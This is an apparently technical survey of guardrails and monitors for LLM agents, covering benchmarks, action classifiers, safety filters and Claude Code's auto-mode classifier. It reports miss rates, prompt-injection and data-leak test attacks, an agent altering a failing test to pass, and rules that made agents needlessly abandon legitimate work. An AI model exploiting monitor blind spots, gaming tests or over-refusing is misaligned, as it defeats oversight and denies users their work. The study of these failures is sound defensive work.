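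Finally, developers test the guard on material absent from its training. Wen and colleagues split PolicyGuardBench so that no trajectory appears in both the training and test sets, since a guard could otherwise score well by remembering trajectories. They also cut trajectories off after one to five steps to test whether a guard can detect a violation before it happens. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk, malicious instructions from the user and instructions planted in outside content. On six other sources, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 49.6% for the same model before training and 76.8% for a guard trained on all eight.

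Live tests can reveal that a guardrail makes an agent complete fewer harmless tasks, which classification tests don't show. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, StepGuard cut the agent's score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

### OSGuard and DeAction

*OSGuard* tests prompted judges on a problem close to the branch example, in which the user's request is harmless and no attacker is involved, but the agent may still damage something while carrying it out. Its action-level test has 324 proposed actions on a desktop computer, of which human annotators labelled 80 allowed, 116 unrelated to the task and 128 unsafe.

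Precision on unsafe actions is the share of the guard's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe actions that the guard labels unsafe. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 averages F1 over the three labels.

The best judge, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 79.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.80. On unsafe actions, its precision was 0.84 and its F1 was 0.76, which implies a recall of about 0.69. A judge using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.48, while DeAction on the same Claude model had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.21. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

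DeAction would stop more unsafe actions than its recall suggests, because the harness also blocks actions labelled "unrelated". It failed to label about 101 unsafe actions as unsafe. But its published scores imply that it labelled only about 53 of the 244 unrelated or unsafe actions as allowed, so the harness would still have blocked at least 48 of the 101. By the same arithmetic, the plain Claude judge would have let through about 39 of the 244 but blocked about 24 of the 80 actions that should have been allowed, compared with about 7 for DeAction, so neither is clearly better at deciding what to block. DeAction's low recall matters more if the "unsafe" label also triggers something else, such as an alert to a person.

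Even so, DeAction's accuracy was 58% here, against 84% on MisActBench, the test its own developers built. Part of the drop must come from having three labels to choose from instead of two. The mix of cases probably matters too. In MisActBench, 56% of the bad actions come from agents obeying planted instructions. Ning and colleagues found these the easiest to recognise, because the planted text itself reveals them, while the agent's own mistakes were harder. In live tests with planted instructions, DeAction reduced successful attacks on a Claude agent from 60% to 6%, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle payments-retry.

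The full-task part of OSGuard has 45 tasks. Each keeps the original instruction but changes the computer's state so that an easy shortcut does harm. In one, the user asks the agent to commit and push a project's changes, but the project folder now contains a file with a secret key. A safe agent leaves that file out of the commit, but a guard may well mistake the command to add every file for normal progress.

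Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the Gemini judge, it again completed 28 safely, while unsafe completions fell to 15 and two tasks stopped after repeated refusals. The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that had succeeded without it. Differences of one or two runs could easily be chance, but the judge's 80% accuracy on single actions clearly did not bring a comparable improvement in whole tasks. One apparent reason is that the judge was right only half the time on actions taken from these modified tasks.

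### ATBench and the guard that flags everything

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, test whether guards can judge finished trajectories. Their 1,000 synthetic trajectories average nine turns and use 1,954 different tools. In some, an early event causes harm only several steps later. Since 503 trajectories are safe and 497 unsafe, the published precision and recall determine both error rates:

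| Guard | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on text | 96% | 1% | 7.3 |
| AgentDoG, trained on trajectories | 11% | 61% | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 29% | 18% | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 13% | 40% | 76.7 |
| A guard that flags everything | 0% | 100% | 66.4 |

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all the unsafe trajectories, which supports the move from screening text to judging actions. AgentDoG caught most of them but also flagged three-fifths of the safe ones, and its F1 is less than five points above that of a guard that flags everything. A guard can get a high F1 by flagging too much when half the examples are unsafe. In ordinary work, where nearly every action is acceptable, a guard that flags so many safe actions would be unusable as a gate.

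AgentDoG also has an advantage on ATBench, which is the AgentDoG project's own benchmark. StepGuard, which has an F1 of 71.2 on ATBench, was trained on trajectories whose tools and risks its developers sampled using ATBench's method.

Identifying the cause of harm proved much harder than detecting it. In unsafe trajectories, GPT-5.4 correctly named the source of risk 33.6% of the time and the way the agent failed 13.5% of the time. AgentDoG did somewhat better, at 46.8% and 16.5%. A guard that sends advice back to the agent may therefore be right to refuse an action but give the agent the wrong reason.

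### UniGuard and transfer between kinds of input

The same harmful act can reach a guard as a user's request, as a tool call deep in a trajectory or as a breach of a written policy. Pham and colleagues tested whether guards trained on one kind of input work on the others, and built UniGuard to improve on those guards. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, generated versions of each as conversations and as single-agent and multi-agent trajectories, and trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on all the versions together.

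Besides the classification and calibration losses, they used a contrastive loss. The model turns each version i into a vector zᵢ of fixed length, so that the product of two vectors measures their similarity. For another version p of the same case with the same label, the loss is:

−log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/T) ÷ Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/T)]

The sum runs over the other examples in the comparison, and T controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when versions of the same case are close together and other cases are further away. After training, a version's nearest neighbour came from the same case 43% of the time, up from 3%.

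The table gives F1 on three tests, with calibration error in brackets. DynaBench, like PolicyGuardBench, asks whether behaviour breaks a stated policy.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| AgentDoG | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
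| UniGuard | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |
| A guard that flags everything | 66.4 | 59.5 | – |

PolicyGuard-4B has the highest score on PolicyGuardBench, whose data it was trained on, and the lowest on ATBench. AgentDoG has the highest score on ATBench, but on PolicyGuardBench it scores barely higher than a guard that flags everything. A team that buys a specialised guard based on its published score could get very little protection if the team's own inputs differ from the benchmark's.

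The evidence for UniGuard is weaker than it first appears. Pham and colleagues emphasise that it improved on the model they started from by 45 F1 points on average and rivals much larger systems. But its F1 on ATBench is exactly what a guard would get by flagging every trajectory, and GPT-5.2's is nearly the same. Many combinations of misses and false positives give that F1, so UniGuard may not flag everything, but the score is no evidence that it can tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. Good calibration wouldn't be evidence of this either, because a guard that gives every trajectory a 50% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated on an evenly divided test, yet useless. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard scores about five points more than it would by flagging everything, which suggests some transfer, though far less than GPT-5.2 achieves.

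The improvement in calibration is still useful if the verdicts are informative. Pham and colleagues tested a setup in which the guard decides confident cases and refers the rest to a person or a stronger model. UniGuard decided 73% of ATBench cases without referral, compared with 34% when trained without the calibration loss.

### Ambiguous policies, disputed labels, synthetic data and unfamiliar tools

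The team's policy might let an agent delete branches that are "no longer in use". Nobody has changed the payments-retry branch for months, but tests run from it every night, so two careful annotators could label its deletion differently. When people relabelled 287 PolicyGuardBench pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, and most disagreements came from ambiguous policies or from trajectories requiring specialist knowledge. Above about 90% accuracy, a guard may therefore only be getting better at copying one set of annotators. Wen and colleagues had also removed policies that were too broad or impossible to verify, so the benchmark leaves out much of the vagueness a guard would encounter in deployment.

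Annotators agree more readily on whether something went wrong than on what went wrong. When five reviewers checked all of ATBench, they changed 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe but 165 of the more detailed labels. In a separate study, people agreed only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed, so part of GPT-5.4's poor score on that question reflects unclear categories. In the branch record, for example, the programmer's vague wording contributed as much as the agent's own error, but Li and colleagues' eight sources of risk don't include an honest user who gives a vague instruction. An annotator would have to choose the agent's error, as the record does.

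Scores for the same model also vary between papers. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 76.7 on ATBench in Li and colleagues' own evaluation and 69.8 in the StepGuard paper. A difference of a few points between guards tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Training a guard on synthetic data can improve its accuracy on real agents' records. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated trajectories, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a set of such records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. But generated trajectories contain only the categories of mistake that somebody thought to include, and a guard trained on another model's labels can learn that model's errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A team that has kept records of its own agents' mistakes could reduce these problems by adding those records to the training data.

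Unfamiliar tools are hard to judge because a guard's information about a tool comes mainly from its name, description and output. In ATBench, the hardest source of risk for models to identify was a tool that secretly did something harmful. AgentDoG identified it in 24% of cases, and three general models almost never did. New agents bring new tools, and *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) had to adapt ATBench's categories separately for OpenClaw and Codex. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard works with tools unlike those in its training data.

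## Guardrails that predict consequences or learn rules from past failures

A guard that judges one action at a time can miss a step that does no harm itself but leaves no safe way to continue. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, show this in a simulated online shop. An agent has a budget of $50 and seven items worth $469.89 in its cart, and can remove only five before checkout. Without a guardrail, a Llama model first removes the items that cost $68.50 and $23.95, then one that costs $14.47. Each removal lowers the total, so a check on single actions gives no reason to block any of them. But after the third removal, the lowest total still possible is $50.99, and the model eventually checks out at $118.98.

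Harm can build up in the same way in conversation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* describes systems that drift into giving unsuitable advice through replies that are each acceptable on their own. It recommends a practice from robotics, where engineers have long put a separate safety layer around controllers they cannot fully predict. Pandya and colleagues borrow the safety filter from control theory. The filter replaces an action if it would make a later failure unavoidable.

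### The safety value

To build a safety filter, engineers first define failure as a set of states of the world, such as a crash or a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. A margin function ℓ measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once failure has happened. For a car, the margin can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart's total.

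A positive margin does not make a state safe. In the team's driving tests, the car moves at a constant speed and has a turning radius of 12 metres, so one metre in front of an obstacle it has not crashed but certainly will. Pandya and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if some course of action avoids failure from then on. The safety value V is the smallest margin the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible:

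V(z) = max over a of Q(z, a)

Q(z, a) = min { ℓ(s₊), E[V(z₊)] }

- z is the agent's information about its situation, encoded from its recent observations and actions.
- a is an action the agent could take next.
- s₊ is the state of the world after that action, and ℓ(s₊) is its margin.
- z₊ is the agent's information once it has observed the result.
- E is the average over the possible results.
- Q(z, a) is the smallest margin to expect if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible.

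If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The formula takes a minimum so that good driving before a crash can't make up for the crash, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over time.

The guardrail's monitor estimates Q for the action the agent proposes and lets the action run if Q is positive. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest Q. Most guardrails for language-model agents have a monitor but no fallback policy, so they can only refuse actions. Refusing can itself cause harm, as when a car heading for an obstacle crashes because it didn't steer.

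### A two-step example

Suppose an agent manages an account that holds $120 and must not fall below $50, so the margin is the balance minus $50. The team needs software today, and the agent can either start a $5 trial or buy a $40 licence. The trial renews tomorrow for $90 unless the agent pays $70 to cancel it. The task ends after tomorrow's step.

| First action | Balance | Margin | Best second action | Margin after it | Q |
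|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the trial | $115 | 65 | Pay $70 to cancel | −5 | −5 |
| Buy the licence | $80 | 30 | Spend nothing more | 30 | 30 |

A one-step check would rank the trial first because its margin is 65. The recursion gives the trial a Q of −5, the smaller of 65 and −5. The monitor therefore blocks the trial, and the fallback policy buys the licence. V at the start is 30.

Standard reinforcement learning methods do not work directly with this recursion, so Pandya and colleagues train on a discounted version:

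Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s₊) + γ · min { ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) }

Here a₊ is the next action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later margins count. The team used 0.99 for each step in the world. The trial's Q is then 0.01 × 65 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.3, so the monitor still blocks it. With γ at 0.9, Q would be 6.5 − 4.5 = 2, and the monitor would let the agent start the trial. A guardrail that discounts the future too heavily therefore makes the same mistake as a one-step check.

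The original recursion also has a weakness in that it takes an average, so a likely good outcome can outweigh an unlikely disaster. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 30 and a 10% chance of leading to −50, the average is 22, which counts as safe. Pandya and colleagues mention a version from control theory that assumes the worst case, but they do not use it.

### Tests in driving, shopping and driver assistance

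The guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation, tries actions in a simulator and learns from the margins that follow, so nobody has to label actions as safe or unsafe. The model's score for each possible next token serves as Q. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the task.

In the driving test, a simulated car must pass two obstacles, and at each step the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The problem is small enough that the team could approximate optimally safe behaviour by training a guardrail on the car's exact position. This guardrail reached the goal in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%, presumably in part because some starting positions made failure unavoidable. ReGuard, which had only the text, reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, prompted to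 do the same job with minimal reasoning, reached it in 39.5%. Newer models, or GPT-5 with more time to reason, might do much better.

Pandya and colleagues also trained the small Llama model on verdicts about single actions. The trained model reached the goal in 44.4% of runs when another language model supplied the verdicts, and in 81.9% when the near-optimal guardrail supplied them, which was more often than ReGuard. Training on single actions can therefore work if the verdicts reflect each action's later consequences, but such verdicts are hard to get outside a toy problem.

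ReGuard's monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of safe actions but missed 44% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well its fallback policy could recover. ReGuard comes with no formal guarantee that it prevents failures.

In a second driving test, three other Llama models drove and the guardrail stepped in only when its monitor predicted failure. ReGuard raised the success rate of all three. For comparison, the team trained a classifier like Llama Guard on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next step would end in failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by stopping the simulation, which is not an option for a real moving car. The models it guarded reached the goal no more often than they did alone. Adding a fallback policy barely helped, even the one that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time, because the classifier's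 warnings often came too late to steer away. This is the team's best evidence that a guardrail has to look more than one step ahead.

The other two tests are weaker evidence. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, while the Llama models without it kept four or five. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget with no special training, so a capable model may already plan this far ahead.

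In the driver-assistance test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another Llama model. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent. But ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, taken from the near-optimal guardrail, so the test mostly measures whether ReGuard could persuade the driver. The training objective covered the car's safety but not the accuracy of the stated reasons.

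### Office work without a simulator

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows whether an outcome is safe, and that many kinds of agent work don't have one. They also train each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure, so a team that changed its policy might have to retrain the guardrail.

Engineers could test the deletion of payments-retry on a copy of the server, but the copy would need to include the colleague's test schedule to show the harm, which is that her nightly tests fail. They would also need a margin, meaning a measure of how close the agent is to failure. For a car approaching a wall, the margin is the remaining distance, but there is no obvious equivalent for whether somebody needs a branch. The engineers could score success as 1 and failure as −1, but the guardrail would then get no sign of danger until the failure itself,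 which would probably make learning much slower.

Some researchers replace the simulator with a world model, which predicts how an action will change the agent's environment. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model for computer-using agents and asks it about both immediate and delayed risks. *DreamGuard* (2026) argues that repeating this reasoning before every action takes a lot of computation, and proposes a more efficient world model built to estimate risk.

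Giving an agent predictions does not guarantee that it will act more safely. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that the predictions can be unreliable, and that even reliable ones may not change the agent's decision as intended. Integrating the predictions more closely into the agent's decision-making did not always help. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents rarely consulted a world model when doing so was optional, and sometimes misread its output.

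Office work often needs less foresight than driving because waiting is usually safe. In the simulated shop, a rule blocking checkout for any cart above $50 would have prevented the overspending, although the user would have gone without the purchase. For payments-retry, the agent can fall back to leaving the branch alone and asking. Prediction is more useful when stopping also does damage, such as when an agent is halfway through a database migration and the service cannot run until the migration finishes.

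### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

Records of past failures can also replace a simulator, since they show what went wrong without requiring a model of the agent's environment. *AgentGuard* starts from 642 documented failures by coding agents in 382 tasks. Each task has several steps, one of which contains a deliberate problem: an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. A good agent handles the problem and completes the other steps.

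The developers divided the failures by task, so that no task contributed to both the rules and the test. They derived the rules from 461 failures on 282 tasks and kept 100 tasks for testing. From each failure, the method extracts the situation, the agent's action, the outcome, the evidence and the stage of work. It then writes a rule with five fields: when the rule applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and at which stage to apply it. In the paper's example, an agent assigned to fix a bug changes the failing test instead. The resulting rule forbids changing the test to get past the failure, unless the task includes correcting the test, and directs the agent to fix the code and rerun the test.

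The method merges duplicate rules. It also absorbs a narrow rule into a broader one, but only if the broader rule restricts no additional legitimate work. This reduced 461 findings to 15 rules. One requires the agent to verify its target and authority before any version-control or remote action. For the branch task, if the user asks for a clean-up without naming branches, a rule in this form might prohibit the agent from deleting anything from the shared server and require it to list the remote branches for confirmation instead.

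The agent loads the relevant rules before it acts, but the rules are only instructions in its context. Nothing intercepts a tool call, so AgentGuard is not a guardrail in the strict sense of a check outside the agent, and it works only if the agent follows the instructions. Its developers ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, three times on each of the 100 test tasks without the rules and three times with them:

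| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal | 207 of 300 runs (69.0%) | 80 (26.7%) |
| The agent handled the deliberate problem correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| The agent completed all feasible legitimate work | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| The agent needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| The run succeeded in every respect | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

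Three reviewers also judged how the rules changed each run. They concluded that the rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 of the 300 runs and introduced it in 7. In 55 runs, the rules prevented some legitimate work, including 29 of the runs in which they had also prevented something worse. Running costs rose by only 2.5%.

The drop in completed work from 49% to 42% is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so the rules may still have reduced completed work. The rise in needless refusals is significant. An agent that encountered one of the rules often gave up on the safe parts of the task too.

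The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from learning the rules from failures, because no third group of runs had handwritten rules or a general warning to be careful, either of which might have achieved part of the benefit. Reviewers could also see which runs had the rules. All the tasks came from a collection in which agents had already failed, and the runs used a single repository, so 69% is not an estimate of how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary work.

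### Symbolic guardrails and their guarantees

A symbolic guardrail is a rule that ordinary program code enforces. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* argues that researchers neglect such rules in favour of trained guards, which make violations less likely but cannot rule them out. In one benchmark, an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already been flown, because the rule against it was in the prompt and the cancellation tool did not compare the dates.

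The paper covers six mechanisms:

- checking a tool's inputs against stored data, for instance that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it
- rejecting output in the wrong format
- requiring tool calls in a certain order
- controlling which information can reach the agent
- having the program itself, and not the model, ask the user for confirmation
- replacing the model's reply with a fixed text

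The researchers classified every relevant requirement in three benchmarks, which cover an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and that 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks.

They then measured how often agents broke the enforceable requirements when these appeared only in the prompt. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one in 52% of tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. With the rules in code, the rate was zero by construction. The test did not measure violations of the other 26% of requirements.

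With the rules, GPT-4o completed 48% of the airline tasks, up from 36% without them, and GPT-5 completed 70%, up from 68%, but neither difference is statistically significant. The in-car assistant's completion rate rose from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant increase. The researchers credit the error messages that explain each refusal, and this explanation fits the results from ActPlane.

All this depends on a precise written policy. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 61% state no safety requirements, and another 24% give only broad goals such as refusing anything unsafe. For the medical assistant, the researchers had language models draft the policy and left out ten enforceable rules because a medical expert was needed to supply details such as the correct dosage units. No benchmark for general-purpose agents contained precise rules that applied across tasks.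 A coding agent with a shell is a general-purpose agent, so 74% is probably too optimistic for the branch task.

### Model-run checks in Guardian Agent Bench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three checks that it calls rule-based. One looks for missing or invalid inputs to a tool, another for a necessary tool that the agent has skipped, and the last for redundant or irrelevant calls. People wrote the descriptions of what to look for, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three checks, so they are prompted judges with narrow jobs and give no guarantees. If a call fails a check, the agent receives the reason and can try again up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

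The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of them. With the checks, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%) but failed 2 of the 429 it had passed without them (0.5%). Across six models, the checks raised overall accuracy by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. For every model, they raised it more than safety instructions in the system prompt, which changed accuracy by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

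Most of these failures are mistakes in doing the task rather than dangerous actions. In 46% to 57% of the failures by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the model left out a necessary call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. A guardrail that only checks whether a proposed call is harmful would miss such omissions, so a separate check for skipped tools is useful. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also fell from 82.3% on tasks with one sequential step to 51.2% on tasks with seven.

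The 0.5% is the share of runs that succeeded without the checks but failed with them. It is not comparable with a false-positive rate for single actions, because the checks may also have stopped acceptable calls in runs that still succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped to generate the scenarios and judged the results, so a guardrail based on the same model may apply similar criteria for a correct answer. However, the judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

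### Policies for rules and policies for judgement

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce: requirements about tone, bans on made-up information, conversational procedures, and those that depend on common sense. Teams can sometimes make such a requirement enforceable by replacing it with a cruder rule. The airline's agent, for example, may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer uses the exact word "compensation", but it would ignore customers who ask for their money back without using that word.

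| Policy | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Never cancel a flight that has already been flown. | A rule that compares dates |
| Never check out a cart above the budget. | A rule at checkout, with prediction if the purchase has to go through |
| Delete a remote branch only after the user confirms it. | A rule that shows the branch's name and waits for a click |
| Do not state facts that neither the user nor a tool has supplied. | A judge that compares the reply with its sources |
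| Delete only branches that nobody needs. | A judge, if it has information about who uses the branch |
| Keep a moving car from crashing. | Prediction with a fallback policy |

A precise rule is better when a team can write one and a mistake would do serious harm, because a trained guard would add errors to a decision that code can get right every time. Learned rules like AgentGuard's suit mistakes that recur but depend on the situation. Once a team understands the most serious of these mistakes, it can rewrite the rules for them as code.

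The confirmation rule for remote branches requires the programmer's approval before the agent can delete payments-retry through the controlled tool, but the programmer may not know about the colleague's tests either.

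## False alarms, missed actions and cost in a deployed guardrail

Claude Code's auto mode makes decisions like the one about payments-retry for ordinary users, many times in a session. Anthropic and outside researchers have each measured how often it gets them wrong. The miss rates they found range from under 6% to over 80%, mostly because the tests differ.

### What the classifier receives

Most of the agent's calls never reach the prompted judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier, because fixed rules allow reads, as well as edits inside the project. Those edits are allowed because the user can undo them through version control. Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python script. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. It checks everything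 else, including web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic chose a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after trying other combinations. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on real overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the chosen version can't tell whether the agent found it in a listing or made it up.

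The classifier's instructions have a fixed part and a part that users can edit. The fixed part tells the classifier to judge an action by what it would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier must assess the script's contents. It must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a batch the agent selected.

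The editable part lists what the organisation trusts, what to block and which exceptions to make. By default, it has more than twenty rules that block actions such as disabling logs or changing jobs the agent did not create, and it lists only the current repository as trusted. Anthropic advises organisations to add their own repositories, storage and domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. Some false alarms therefore come from missing entries in the trusted list rather than classification errors.

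### Two stages and the response to a refusal

In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the output is no, the call runs. If it is yes, the same model processes the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding, and the second output determines whether the call runs. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

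When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the refusal. It usually finds one, in which case a false alarm adds only one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. At launch, it ended the process if no user was present.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The second agent treats the first agent's instruction as if a user had given it, so everything in the task looks authorised to a check based on the user's words. The classifier therefore checks the instruction against the user's request at the handover, when that comparison is still possible, and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back.

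### What has changed since March 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan. It recommended using the feature in isolated environments and warned that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The default classifier has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. The documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

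Several of the changes give the classifier more information. It now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It is also told whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. Anthropic also added "hard denies", a category of action that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has said. By default, this category includes sending secrets or code to an outside party. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

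Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested one round of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. None of the additions would help much with payments-retry, because the programmer's own copy of the repository doesn't show who depends on a branch on the server.

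### The launch figures

At launch, Anthropic reported the errors after the first stage alone and after both stages:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

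The second stage can only release calls that the first stage has flagged, so it lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. The first stage stopped 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the second released about 810 of them. Among the synthetic leaks, the second stage raised the number of misses from 18 to 57.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate for actions of this kind could be about half or nearly twice the published one. The 6.6% figure is not a whole number of cases out of 52, which suggests that Anthropic averaged several runs. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

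In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but every version it tested did more harm than good.

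### Why most blocks can be mistaken

A false-positive rate of 0.4% looks negligible next to a miss rate of 17%, but acceptable actions are far more common than unacceptable ones. Let b be the share of all calls that are unacceptable, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Then:

Share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is unacceptable. Among 10,000 calls, 10 are then unacceptable, and the classifier blocks about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40. Only 17% of its blocks are correct. The result depends heavily on b, for which Anthropic's launch post gives no figure:

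| Unacceptable calls | Correct blocks in 10,000 calls | False blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |

Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long session. If each acceptable call has a 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false block in 200 calls is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in tasks that look suspicious throughout, so fewer sessions would have any, but some would have many.

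This arithmetic makes it hard to judge a guardrail by how often it intervenes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a refusal by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at the launch rate, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 calls. Somebody would have to examine the refused calls to tell whether refusing them was useful.

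### Where to set the threshold

A guardrail whose blocks are mostly wrong can still be worth having. It depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is unacceptable, given everything the guardrail has received. Let C_miss be the cost of letting an unacceptable action through and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. If the guardrail allows the action, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it blocks the action, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when:

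p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to:

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a false block delays the agent by a minute while it finds another way, and wrongly deleting payments-retry loses the team two hours. The guardrail should then block the deletion if the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1 ÷ 121, or 0.8%, so it should block even when there is a 99% chance that the deletion is fine. If the agent is instead working overnight with nobody there, and a false block ends the run and wastes eight hours, the threshold rises to 480 ÷ 600, or 80%, and the guardrail should allow all but the most obviously wrong deletions. The right threshold therefore depends as much on what happens after a refusal as on the harm that the guardrail is there to prevent.

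The same reasoning applies to auto mode's second stage. If 1 call in 1,000 is unacceptable, the second stage prevents about 809 false blocks per 10,000 calls but lets through about one more unacceptable action. It is worth using unless one missed action does more harm than about 780 false blocks. If 1 call in 100 is unacceptable, that threshold drops to about 77. A company that runs agents on live databases might well judge a miss to be worse than either number of false blocks, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

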